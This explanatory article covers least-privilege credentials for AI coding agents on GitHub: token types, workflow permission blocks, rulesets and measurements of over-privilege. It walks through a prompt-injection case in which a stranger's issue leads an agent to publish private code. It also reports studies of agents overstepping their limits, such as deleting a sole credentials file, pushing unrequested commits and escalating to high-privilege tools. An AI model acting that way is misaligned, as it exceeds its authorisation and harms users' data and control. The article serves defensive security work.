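# Least-privilege access for AI agents working on software repositories

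## What does least privilege mean for an AI agent working on a repository?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or user should hold only the permissions its task requires. It dates from the time-sharing computers of the 1970s and now has to be applied to AI coding agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out through a tool, and reading the result before choosing the next. To work on a software project's files and settings, it needs a credential (also called a token), a string that lets its holder use granted permissions at a service such as GitHub. That credential often permits far more than the task requires.

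### The repository and the agent's work in it

A repository holds a software project's files and their history of changes. Developers on a team seldom edit the main line directly. They record their edits on a branch, which is a separate line of changes, and push (upload) it to the hosting service. They then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main line, and other people can read the edits, comment on them, and accept or reject them. Most repositories also have a list of issues, which are bug reports and requests, and in a public repository usually anyone with an account can write one. An automated workflow is a set of jobs that the service runs when an event occurs. A push, for instance, may start a job that builds the software and runs its tests. If that job ends in an error, developers say the build is failing.

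A coding agent can read issues and code, edit files, run tests, push a branch, open a pull request and set off a workflow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a user who will serve as the running example. The user maintains a public repository, A, contributes to another public repository, D, and owns 48 private ones. The user first asks the agent to summarise open issues and, later the same afternoon, to fix a failing build in A. The two tasks need quite different access, even though they come from the same person.

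### One action, from request to permission check

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the open issues in repository A. The model receives the request along with descriptions of the tools it can use, and it produces a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool ("list issues") and its arguments (repository A, open issues only). The software around the model passes the call to the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for how agents discover and call tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and GitHub publishes one for its own platform.

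The server turns the call into a web request and attaches the user's credential. GitHub then checks whose credential it is and what it covers, and either returns the issues or rejects the request. The text of any returned issues goes into the model's context, which is the text the model uses to work out its next step.

GitHub's final check compares the operation and resource with the credential, regardless of the task. If the credential covers all 50 repositories, a request to read a private repository's code passes just as easily as a request to list A's issues, even though nobody asked for the code. Parkinson and colleagues add that access is usually fixed when someone issues the credential, and that the model cannot see what access it has while choosing among tools.

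In their example, summarising one repository's issues takes two read-only tools with access to that repository. But if the user connects the agent with a classic personal access token, an older and broad kind of GitHub credential, and gives it the "repo" scope, the agent gets roughly 40 tools that work on all of the user's repositories, and 16 of them can make changes.

### Permission, credential and effective authority

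Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the principle its standard wording: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was to limit the harm a program can do by accident or error. They also wanted to make auditing easier, because when someone misuses a privilege, investigators need only look at the programs that held it. Both reasons apply even when there is no attacker, which matters for agents because some of the harm they do involves none.

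The word "privilege" covers permissions, credentials and effective authority, which can differ for an agent. A permission is an allowed operation on a resource, such as writing to a repository's contents. A credential is the means of using permissions. Effective authority is wider than either. Parkinson and colleagues define it as the set of operations on resources that the agent can cause at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. In a mailing-list discussion, Karp (2026) illustrates the difference with a caller who has permission to use a service that updates a database in response. The caller therefore has the authority to make that update without any permission on the database itself.

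Workflows can give an agent more effective authority in a repository than its permissions list shows. An agent that can write files in the repository can edit a test script and push the branch. The push may start a workflow that runs the edited script with its own credential, perhaps one that can publish a release. The agent's permissions list includes only writing files. Let $N$ be the permissions the task needs, $P$ the permissions the agent holds and $E$ its effective authority. Over-privilege is $P \setminus N$. An owner can remove all of it and still leave $E$ much larger than $N$.

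Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* says it is unclear whether the 1975 principle of least privilege refers to least permission or least authority, and describes the difference as enormous. For an agent, least authority is the useful reading because a repository's owner cares about what can happen to the repository, not which setting allowed it.

Their comparison of two Unix commands also explains a good deal about tokens. Both commands copy one file to another:

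- In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user hands the program two names. The program has to open the files itself, so it must be able to open any file that the user might have named.
- In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files first and hands over only those. The program needs no other access to do its job, although ordinary systems give it more anyway.

An agent with a broad token is like the `cp` command, which receives file names as text and runs with all of its user's permissions. The agent receives repository names as text, and its token works for whichever repository is named. Those names can come from anywhere, including from strangers.

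### How an agent comes to misuse what it holds

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to how language models work. A model predicts the next token (here a fragment of text, not a credential) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Databases had a similar problem with hostile input, which programmers solved by sending commands and data separately. David C thinks prompt injection may never get a complete fix of that kind.

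The agent's loop adds to the risk. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains that an agent that decides one step at a time feeds each tool result into its next decision, so a sentence hidden in one result can redirect everything the agent does next. In the running example, a stranger writes an issue in D that tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent reads the issue because the user asked for a summary. It then reads the private repositories and opens a pull request on D with their contents. Parkinson and colleagues base this case on an attack that security researchers reported in 2025. Every call in the attack can pass GitHub's check because the user has access to all of those repositories. The danger comes from giving the agent private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out at the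 same time.

Computer security has an old name for this pattern, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a commercial time-sharing company. The compiler had the right to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the billing file, which was in that same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's for each file.

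Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler an object that both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it, so that a file name alone grants no access. The closest equivalent for an agent is a credential that covers only the repository the user has in mind. If a stranger's issue tells the agent to read other private repositories, those requests will then fail. The remedy carries over only in part, because an agent that reads repository A's issues and has write access to A can still follow a stranger's instruction about A. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. David C also cites a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under that rule, an agent reading the public issues of repository D would have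 about as much access as any member of the public, which is enough to summarise them.

An agent can also exceed its authorisation with no attacker present. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it changed something or read from a sensitive location. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy up a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one, named `.env.old`, is the only copy of the production credentials. In the illustrated runs, three of the four agent products deleted the credentials file.

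Across 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs, three products mostly let the agent continue without asking. Agents in those products overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. In the fourth product, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, the rates were 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code, so the software around the model evidently matters a great deal.

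The experiment shows that agents overreach on harmless requests, across several products and models, but its rates don't measure how often they do so in ordinary work. Qu and colleagues included a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent would fall into more of its traps than a scripted careful one, which excludes routine tasks where nothing can go wrong. Their automatic judge also flagged some runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong. Against a human check of 50 runs, its precision was 0.76, with all the errors in one category of scenario.

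Telling the agent its limits helps, but how much is uncertain. With one model in Claude Code, removing an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised the rate of overeager behavior from 0.0% to 17.1% on 76 matched scenarios. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points when Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the scenarios.

An agent can overreach in what it does or in what it reads. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) calls the first action overreach and the second data overreach. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes an account of action overreach in which a user asked for a couple of small refactors (tidying code without changing what it does), and the agent committed the result and pushed it to the remote repository without asking. Opening a private repository to add background to an issue summary would be data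 overreach.

A narrowly scoped credential would block that second case. It would not necessarily block the push, since an agent that has to fix code generally needs to push a branch, and it would not protect `.env.old` if the agent is allowed to edit the directory. Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do, but the agent can still do the wrong thing within those limits.

### Why agents are harder to fit than ordinary programs

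The developer of an ordinary program can work out in advance which permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Android app. The app does a fixed set of things, its developer selects permissions to match, and an analyst can read the code to check whether it needs them. An agent has no developer who can do this, because it works from a user's plain-language request and the sequence of steps that makes up its "program" is formed only as it runs.

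The paper's example is a request to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is complete. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and allows nothing else in the user's GitLab session. No one could have written this policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose permission to comment. But by then its context contains text that strangers may have written, and whatever predicts the new policy should not follow instructions in that text. Clearing the context is safe, but it discards what the agent has learned.

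The agent also cannot simply ignore instructions it finds along the way. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent summarising an issue may find that it depends on a second issue, and may sensibly read that one too. Tool documentation also works by changing what the agent does. Useful guidance and prompt injection arrive through the same channel, so telling them apart requires checking where the text came from and how far it moves the agent from its task. Leaving that judgement to a model is risky because, even if the model is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the cases it gets wrong.

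While the agent is diagnosing the build failure in A, it needs only to read code and logs. If the fault is a typing error, it then needs to write one file on one branch. If the fault lies in the workflow's own settings, or in a library that the user keeps in a private repository, it needs different access. Neither the user nor the agent knows which access the repair needs until the diagnosis is complete. Parkinson and colleagues note that a token that could only read D would have stopped the attack through D's issues but would be useless for fixing A. A grant that covers every task the user might set gives the agent more access than any one task needs. If the grant is narrow, the agent has to ask the user for more access repeatedly, and a user who wants the work finished is likely to approve.

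The available controls limit an agent's access in different ways. Roles set in advance which class of actions an agent may ever perform, regardless of its current task. Attribute-based rules allow or deny each request separately, based on facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Expiring access gives the agent a wider permission when it needs it and removes it automatically after a stated time. With a staged write, the agent has no permission to make the change itself, so it describes the change and a separate component checks it and carries it out. An approval gate holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer allows it.

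## What can each kind of repository token be limited to?

A credential limits what an agent can do directly on GitHub, regardless of what the agent reads or decides to do. Some kinds of credential let an owner set tighter limits than others. An agent may hold any of five kinds of GitHub credential, which differ in whose identity they carry, which repositories they can access and how finely they divide permissions.

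### Personal tokens

A personal access token takes the place of a user's password when a program calls GitHub. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token has the same access as its owner, limited by its scopes or permissions. A user who creates a classic token chooses scopes, which are broad bundles of permissions, but cannot limit the token to particular repositories. When GitHub introduced a replacement for classic tokens in 2022, it described the `repo` scope as giving indefinite access to all data in the private repositories the user can reach.

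GitHub's replacement for its older personal access tokens is the fine-grained personal access token. It still acts as the user, but the user limits it to particular repositories under one account or organisation and sets a level for each permission. At launch it had more than 50 permissions, each of which could be set to "no access", "read" or "read and write". GitHub gave the example of a token that can read issues and do nothing else, not even read the code.

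GitHub is still splitting permissions into smaller ones. Until early 2026, a program that recorded artifact metadata (information about the files a build produces) needed write permission on the repository's contents, so it could also change the code. That metadata now has its own permission, according to GitHub's *New fine-grained permission for artifact metadata is now generally available* (2026).

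Fine-grained tokens also lack some features of classic tokens, so users sometimes still need a classic one. For example, a fine-grained token cannot be used to contribute to a public repository where the user is not a member. If the user in the running example contributes to repository D as an outsider, an agent that opens pull requests there needs a classic token, which cannot be limited to D. With the `repo` scope, that token would also give the agent access to the user's private repositories. The user could instead let the agent push to a fork of D (a copy under the user's own account) with a fine-grained token, and then open the pull request by hand.

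### App tokens, workflow tokens and deploy keys

A GitHub App is an integration with its own identity, and it starts with no permissions. Its developer chooses which permissions it requests, and an account owner installs it on some or all of the account's repositories. To act on those repositories, the app uses its private key to get a one-hour installation token from GitHub.

The request for that token can name up to 500 repositories and any subset of the app's permissions, so the software can get a different token for each task. GitHub will not issue a token that exceeds the installation's own access. Both limits in the request are optional. If the request doesn't list repositories, the token covers all of the installation's repositories, and if it doesn't list permissions, the token gets all of the app's permissions. The private key therefore has to be kept from the agent, which could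 otherwise use it to request a token without these optional limits.

GITHUB_TOKEN is an installation token that GitHub creates for a single workflow job. It comes from an app that GitHub installs on the repository when an owner turns on GitHub Actions, the service that runs workflows. The token can access only the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires no later than when the job finishes. GitHub's remote MCP server doesn't accept it, so an agent that uses that server needs a personal or app token.

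Another restriction on GITHUB_TOKEN is that when a job uses it to push code, the push does not start another workflow. GitHub made this rule to stop workflows from triggering each other endlessly, but it also blocks the quickest way for an agent's edited test script to run with a stronger credential. However, a person's later push can still run the edited script, and the rule exempts two kinds of event that programs send to start workflows. The rule makes the build fix harder to check, because pushing the repair will not start the tests that would show whether it works.

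A deploy key is an SSH key, which Git can use to log in without a password. GitHub attaches it to one repository rather than to a person. It is read-only by default, which suits an agent that only has to download the code, and it works only through Git, so it can't list issues or open pull requests. It is a poor choice for write access, because GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* equates a key with write access to an organisation member with admin access, or to a collaborator on a personal repository. A deploy key also never expires, and it keeps working after its creator loses access to the repository.

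| Credential | Identity | Repositories | Permissions | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | The user | Every repository the user can reach | Broad scopes | The user; organisation owners can block classic tokens from their organisation |
| Fine-grained personal token | The user | Chosen repositories of one owner, plus read access to all public ones | A separate level for each permission | The user; organisation owners can withdraw its access to their organisation |
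| App installation token | The app | Up to 500 named repositories, or the whole installation | Any subset of the app's permissions | The app's operator, through GitHub's API |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | GitHub's own app on the repository | The workflow's repository | A separate level for each permission | GitHub ends it with the job |
| Deploy key | The repository | One | Read, or read and write | Anyone who manages the repository's settings |

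The last column matters less to the user in the running example than to a company. If the 48 private repositories belong to a personal account, there is no organisation owner to notice a forgotten token and revoke it.

### The permissions block of a workflow

The author of a workflow sets the level of its GITHUB_TOKEN in the workflow file, in a block such as this one:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
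  issues: read
```

Each line in the block above sets a permission to `read`, `write` or `none`, and `write` includes `read`. GitHub sets any permission missing from the block to `none` (GitHub, 2021), except metadata (basic information about the repository), which always stays readable. A job with this block can therefore read code and issues but cannot comment on an issue or push a branch.

The rule about missing lines applies only if the workflow has a permissions block. Without one, the token takes the default chosen in GitHub's web settings. In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) count fourteen permissions that a block can set, and they warn that a workflow with no block can leave its token with write access to all of them.

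An author can put the block at the top of the file, where it covers every job, or inside one job. GitHub recommends putting it inside the job, because a job that publishes a release and a job that runs tests need different access. All the steps in a job still share one token, including steps that run other people's code. When a pull request comes from a fork, the token normally gets no write access, since a stranger may have written the code that the job runs. An administrator can lift that restriction. Organisation owners can also forbid repositories from granting write access.

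### Which write permissions do the most damage?

Moazen and colleagues rated each permission by the harm someone could do with it. Their top category includes write access to contents, deployments and identity tokens. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements of damage.

Write access to contents clearly deserves its rating, because anyone who has it can change the code and add a backdoor. It is also the hardest permission to withhold, since a coding agent can't push a branch without it. An agent fixing a build doesn't need access to deployments, which are releases of the software to the systems where people use it.

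The `id-token` permission allows a job to request an identity token, which is short-lived and proves to a cloud provider which workflow is running. The permission's only levels are `write` and `none`, and GitHub points out that it gives no power to change anything in the repository. The provider decides what the workflow may do with the token, so the risk depends on settings outside GitHub. If the production account accepts sign-ins from repository A's workflows, a job with this permission can get into production, and someone reading only the workflow file would not know this.

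Write access to `actions` does not let its holder modify workflows, contrary to what Moazen and colleagues say in the ratings. It covers operations such as cancelling a run, according to Pkl, a configuration language with a package for writing workflows. GitHub says an app needs the separate Workflows permission to change files in `.github/workflows`. In a forum thread, *Control permissions does not allow adding workflow files*, a developer reports that GitHub rejected a push that added a workflow file even though GITHUB_TOKEN had write access to both contents and actions.

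The Workflows permission deserves to be treated as one of the most dangerous. Each workflow file contains its own permissions block, so an agent that can write these files could push a workflow that requests access the agent lacks and have GitHub run it. A small addition to the agent's permissions $P$ therefore produces a large addition to its effective authority $E$. Withholding the permission doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent with write access to contents can still change any script that an existing workflow runs.

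Moazen and colleagues rate write access to issues as low risk, and mention spam and social engineering. That rating seems right for an ordinary workflow but too low for an agent that can also read private code, because the agent could publish that code in an issue on a public repository. The agent in the running example leaked private code by writing to a public repository.

### The smallest token for each task

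Summarising the issues in repository A takes two combinations of tool and repository, but the classic token allows roughly 2,000, since it offers about 40 tools across the user's 50 repositories. Up to 800 of those combinations involve the 16 tools that can write.

GitHub's MCP server can be set to load only selected groups of tools. This makes mistakes less likely, but the server still holds the broad token. Parkinson and colleagues treat tool servers as potentially hostile because a server can use everything its credential allows. If the agent can also run shell commands and find the token, it can use the token without going through the tools. With a narrow token, the choice of tools matters much less, because GitHub rejects calls that the token doesn't cover.

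Because A is public, the token for the issue summary needs no added permissions. Every fine-grained token can read public repositories, and a classic token with no scopes can read public information. The user's mistake was choosing the `repo` scope, which gave the agent access to 48 private repositories for a task that any visitor to the website could do. If A were private, the narrowest sufficient token would cover only A, with `issues: read`.

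For the build fix, the software that issues tokens could make two requests to GitHub. The first is for the diagnosis:

```json
{
  "repositories": ["A"],
  "permissions": { "contents": "read", "actions": "read" }
}
```

This lets the agent read the code and the record of the failed run. Once it knows what to change, a second request gets a token for the repair:

```json
{
  "repositories": ["A"],
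  "permissions": { "contents": "write", "pull_requests": "write" }
}
```

The agent can now push a branch and open a pull request. It cannot edit workflow files, and the issuing software should add that permission only if the diagnosis shows that the fault is in a workflow file. If the software has left out a permission the agent needs, GitHub returns an error with a response header that lists the required permission.

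A user who prefers a personal token can start from a template in GitHub's documentation called "Update code and open a pull request". It grants write access to contents, pull requests and workflows. GitHub advises removing the workflow permission if it isn't needed. Most build fixes don't need it, so using the template unchanged for them gives the agent one of the most dangerous permissions unnecessarily.

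Making a new personal token for each task soon becomes impractical because someone has to fill in a form each time and GitHub allows each user only 50 fine-grained tokens. An app has to be set up only once, and its software can then request tokens automatically.

Even a carefully chosen token may not fit the task exactly. A token has one list of repositories, $R$, and one list of permissions, $Q$, and it grants every permission on every repository, which is the product $R \times Q$. Suppose that the build fails because of a library in a private repository, L, and that the agent must read L and write to A. The task needs

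$$N = \{(A, \text{write}),\ (L, \text{read})\}.$$

The smallest single token that covers $N$ has $R = \{A, L\}$ and $Q = \{\text{write}\}$, so it can also write to L. Two tokens, one for each repository, would match $N$ exactly, but the tool server would have to choose the right one for each call. Leaks are harder to prevent. The task requires the agent to read private code in L and write to the public repository A, so even with two tokens, an injected instruction to copy code from L into A would pass every check.

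### Access outside the chosen repositories

A token that names one repository may not confine an agent to it. In *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, Haulos claims that app credentials still let an agent access public repositories, and that personal tokens can let it create new repositories.

GitHub's documentation supports the first claim for two kinds of token. Fine-grained personal tokens always include read access to all public repositories, and an app acting on behalf of a user has what GitHub calls implicit permission to read public resources. For installation tokens, GitHub says only that a request succeeds or fails based on the app's permissions, and doesn't mention public repositories. Haulos's evidence on installation tokens comes from testing one system, so an owner who relies on one to keep an agent away from other people's repositories should first test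 that it does.

Reading public repositories gives the agent no secrets, since anyone can read them. But strangers can write the issues and much of the code in them, so an agent that reads other public repositories besides A is exposed to more text that may contain injected instructions.

The claim about creating repositories is true only of some tokens. On GitHub, an app needs either the Administration permission or a narrower one for repository creation. Fine-grained personal tokens launched with the same set of permissions as apps, so one limited to reading A's issues should not be able to create anything. But a classic token can do whatever its owner can do within very broad scopes. Haulos's warning therefore applies mainly to classic tokens, the kind that the user in the running example started with. The warning is serious because a new public repository would give an injected agent somewhere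 to publish private code.

### What a token cannot express

GitHub divides permissions by type of content, and one permission often covers several operations. In GitHub's mapping, creating, commenting on, labelling and updating issues all require write access to issues. An owner therefore can't create a token that only allows commenting, or one that is limited to a single issue. A GitHub token could not express the policy that Christodorescu and colleagues wanted for their GitLab example, which was permission only to comment on issue 745.

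Write access to contents also covers every branch, so a token that can push a fix to a new branch can push it straight to the main branch too, unless another control blocks it.

Repository tokens also offer little control over file paths. Apart from the separate treatment of workflow files, the only exception is an app permission called `single_file`, which GitHub lists alongside contents and issues. In another forum thread, *GitHub App Manifest Flow for single file read/write permission*, a developer found that GitHub requires the path when someone creates the app. This could suit an app that maintains one configuration file, but it's little use for fixing a build, because nobody knows which file needs changing until the agent has found the fault.

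A token also can't be limited to a particular purpose. The `contents: read` permission allows reading code to find a bug and reading the same code to publish it elsewhere, and GitHub receives identical requests in both cases.

### Branch and path rules

Repository owners can make up for some of this with rulesets, which are rules that GitHub applies to the repository itself. A request then succeeds only if the token's permissions and the rules both allow it.

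GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes rules that restrict who can create or update branches whose names match a pattern. Only those on a bypass list can do so, and the list can include roles, teams and GitHub Apps. An owner can stop an agent from updating the main branch by restricting updates to it and leaving the agent's app off the list. Other branch protections can require a person's review before a merge.

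Confining the agent to branches whose names begin with `agent/` takes more work. The owner has to restrict all other branch names, which blocks everyone who is not on the bypass list, and then add the human contributors to that list. This is manageable for a small team but awkward for a project with many contributors.

Push rulesets can restrict file paths, and they check every push on every branch. *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) includes one that blocks any push that changes a file in `.github/workflows`. Since August 2026 these rules can have exceptions. The example in GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) blocks JAR files (packaged Java programs) everywhere except in one directory where a build tool needs them. An owner could perhaps restrict all paths and then make an exception for one directory, which would be close to the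 path-limited token that GitHub doesn't offer.

According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, push rulesets work on private and internal repositories and their forks. Repository A in the running example is public, so the user can't use one there. They can protect A's main line with a branch rule and its workflow files by withholding the Workflows permission, but they have no comparable way to stop the agent from changing other files, such as those in the release scripts directory.

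The bypass list creates a second problem, because the ruleset that ghsioux published always exempts one repository role. If the user holds that role and the agent works with the user's personal token, GitHub treats the agent's push as the user's and lets it through. The rule would then block other contributors but not the agent it was meant to restrict. An owner can avoid this by giving the agent its own identity.

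### Whose identity does the agent carry?

An agent can borrow a person's login, use its own identity, or do both at once. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowing because the agent would inherit all of the person's access and nobody could tell its actions from the person's in the logs. This is a practitioner's opinion, not a research finding, but it agrees with GitHub's documentation on personal tokens.

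Thakker would choose between the other two by asking whom the agent works for. An agent that sorts support tickets does a job for the business. It belongs to no single employee, so it runs as itself, with permission to read the queue and to write only routing information and labels. (On GitHub, as the shared issue permission shows, that last restriction would be hard to achieve.) An agent that does a task for one person should have its own identity and also carry the identity of whoever asked. It may then do only what both of them are allowed to do:

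$$P_{\text{both}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}.$$

A GitHub App can act for a user through a user access token, which the user creates by authorising the app. If the app can write to a repository's contents but the user can only read them, the token gives read access only. In its logs, GitHub lists the user as the actor and marks the access as coming from an app.

With an installation token, GitHub checks the app's permissions but not the user's. Suppose a company's agent runs as an app with write access to repository A, and an employee who may only read A asks it for a change. If the agent pushes the change with an installation token, GitHub accepts it because the app has write access. The employee has used the agent to do something they could not do alone, much as the Tymshare user did with Hardy's compiler. GitHub would reject the same push with a user access token because the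 employee lacks write access.

Some teams instead give the agent an ordinary GitHub account, which GitHub calls a machine user. This also separates the agent's actions from a person's. But every collaborator on a personal repository can write to it, and only organisations can restrict a machine user to reading. In the running example, if the user added the agent's account to a private repository just so the agent could read it, the agent could also change it.

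This user owns A and the private repositories and can do anything in them, so a token that carries both the user's and the app's identities can do whatever the app is permitted to do there. The protection comes from keeping the app's permissions small. Combining the two identities restricts access more in an organisation, where the people who give an agent instructions have different levels of access.

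It also does little against prompt injection. When the agent follows a stranger's instruction in one of D's issues, its requests still carry the identities of the user and the app, and both may have permission. David C cites a rule of thumb that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, the agent could do only what the user, the app and the stranger are all permitted to do. GitHub's tokens don't record who wrote the text that led to a request, so the software around the agent would have to track that.

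## How much unneeded access is granted, and how is the minimum found?

Owners can restrict most repository credentials fairly closely, but available measurements suggest many don't. Published rates of over-privilege range from under half to nearly all, mainly because researchers count different things. Anyone who can open a workflow file or a settings page can look up $P$, the permissions held. Finding $N$, the permissions the task needs, is much harder, and most studies use a stand-in for it.

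### Workflow tokens

Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. They classed a workflow as over-privileged if it could write to its repository as well as read it, and 99.8% met that definition. At the time, GitHub gave write access by default to workflows without a permissions block, and only about 900 of the workflow files had one.

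The figure mostly reflects developers leaving the default permissions unchanged. Koishybayev and colleagues reasoned that automated builds and tests rarely need to change code, but they did not check what each workflow needed. Their sample also favoured workflows that do write, because they found repositories through activity by the bot account that GitHub uses for workflows. They read only the workflow files, so they could not see whether an administrator had chosen read-only access in GitHub's web settings. Developers had also had little time to react, since GitHub (2021) introduced the permissions block in April 2021 and the data end that July.

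GitHub has since made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in personal accounts, new enterprises, and new organisations outside an enterprise, a change it announced in February 2023 (GitHub, 2023). New repositories in an organisation take the organisation's setting, and existing repositories kept their own. Four months later, GitHub (2023) wrote that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need.

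Parkinson and colleagues still cited the 99.8% figure in 2026, but it describes the old default. Older repositories may still have that default. If the user in the running example created repository A before February 2023 and never changed the setting, a workflow in A without a permissions block can probably still write to it.

Moazen and colleagues, who built the tool Granite, examined 500 workflows with 12,916 jobs from GitHub's most-starred repositories. They found that 46.6% of the jobs were over-privileged, meaning that at least one step needed less access than the job as a whole. Because all the steps in a job share one token, a job can be over-privileged even with the tightest possible permissions block. In their example, a job checks the formatting of documents in a pull request. One step needs write access to comment on the pull request, and the same access would let another step,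 which only lists the changed files, approve it.

To estimate what each step needed, they looked up its reusable components, which GitHub calls actions, in a public database that the company StepSecurity maintains. Only jobs with several steps in the database could count as over-privileged, and 6,023 of those 6,212 jobs (97%) did. The 46.6% therefore depends a good deal on how many components the database covers.

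The database also overstates the permissions some steps need. When Moazen and colleagues ran 55 of the flagged jobs, 13 did not use all the permissions listed for their steps, and 42 were still over-privileged. If that proportion held for the whole sample, the overall rate would be closer to 36%.

An agent that runs as one step of a job shares its token with the other steps. If the agent needs write access to push a fix, every other step can write to the repository too, including a third-party step that only installs a compiler.

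The counts depend on the tool used. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compares security scanners on 596 workflows and finds that the scanners interpret the same weaknesses differently, so they report considerably different numbers and types of problems.

### Company tokens and the accounts agents use

*The State of Developer Risk 2026*, from the vendor BlueFlag Security, reports on company credentials. According to Help Net Security's *99% of repository access tokens never expire*, 99% of the repository tokens BlueFlag measured had no expiry date and 84% allowed code changes. About 47% still worked after going unused for more than 90 days. The average developer had not used 61% of their permissions.

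BlueFlag examined the developer and service accounts that AI agents operate under and found that 68% held administrator permissions. In six out of ten organisations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could clone (copy in full) every repository.

BlueFlag Security sells a platform for managing developers' and agents' access, so it benefits from alarming numbers. It also offers companies a free risk assessment and advertises that most of them discover risks they didn't know about. Help Net Security's article mentions a pooled dataset but doesn't say how many organisations or tokens it covers or how BlueFlag chose them. If most of the organisations had asked for an assessment, they may not be typical.

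GitHub's installation tokens last an hour, so the 99% figure can't include many of them and presumably describes personal tokens and other long-lived credentials. Permission to change code isn't excessive in itself, since many tokens exist for that purpose. The tokens that nobody had used for 90 days are better evidence of over-privilege, although a few may belong to jobs that run once a year.

The 68% is a share of accounts, not agents. A coding assistant inherits the access of the developer who runs it, so part of this figure reflects how many developers are administrators. It doesn't show that agents used those permissions, but an agent following an injected instruction could use them.

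### What agents do with access they don't need

Unneeded permissions would matter less if agents didn't use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 simulated scenarios to test whether agents use them. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three of the tools have ordinary access and three have more than the task requires. For example, an agent asked to change an employee's manager can use the normal personnel system, or it can write directly to the employee database and skip the usual checks.

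The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a server being down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent used a high-privilege tool before it had tried every ordinary tool.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest rates, at 64.9% and 55.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The scenarios closest to repository work are those on coding and infrastructure:

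| Model | Coding scenarios | Infrastructure scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.7% | 64.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 59.7% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.2% | 51.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.8% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 26.9% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 25.4% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.1% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.4% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5 | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 7.1% |

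Many agents escalated only after an error. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This is a bad sign for build fixes, where the agent's job is to deal with failures. However, every ordinary tool failed on first use in these scenarios, which is unusual, so the rates don't estimate how often agents escalate in everyday work.

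A model's score may not carry over to other settings either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best here, but it had the highest rate of overreach in Qu and colleagues' scenarios when run in Claude Code. Newer models have replaced most of the eleven models.

One simple response is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models with a label on every tool, such as "write, cost 3/10". The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels in the same format with irrelevant information did not help.

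On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed escalation until the agent had tried each ordinary tool once. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better. In the best configuration, the agent completed 51.1% of scenarios without any high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. In the rest, it either used such a tool or didn't finish. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but can't replace it. Removing unneeded permissions is more reliable, if someone can identify them.

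### Recording what a job uses

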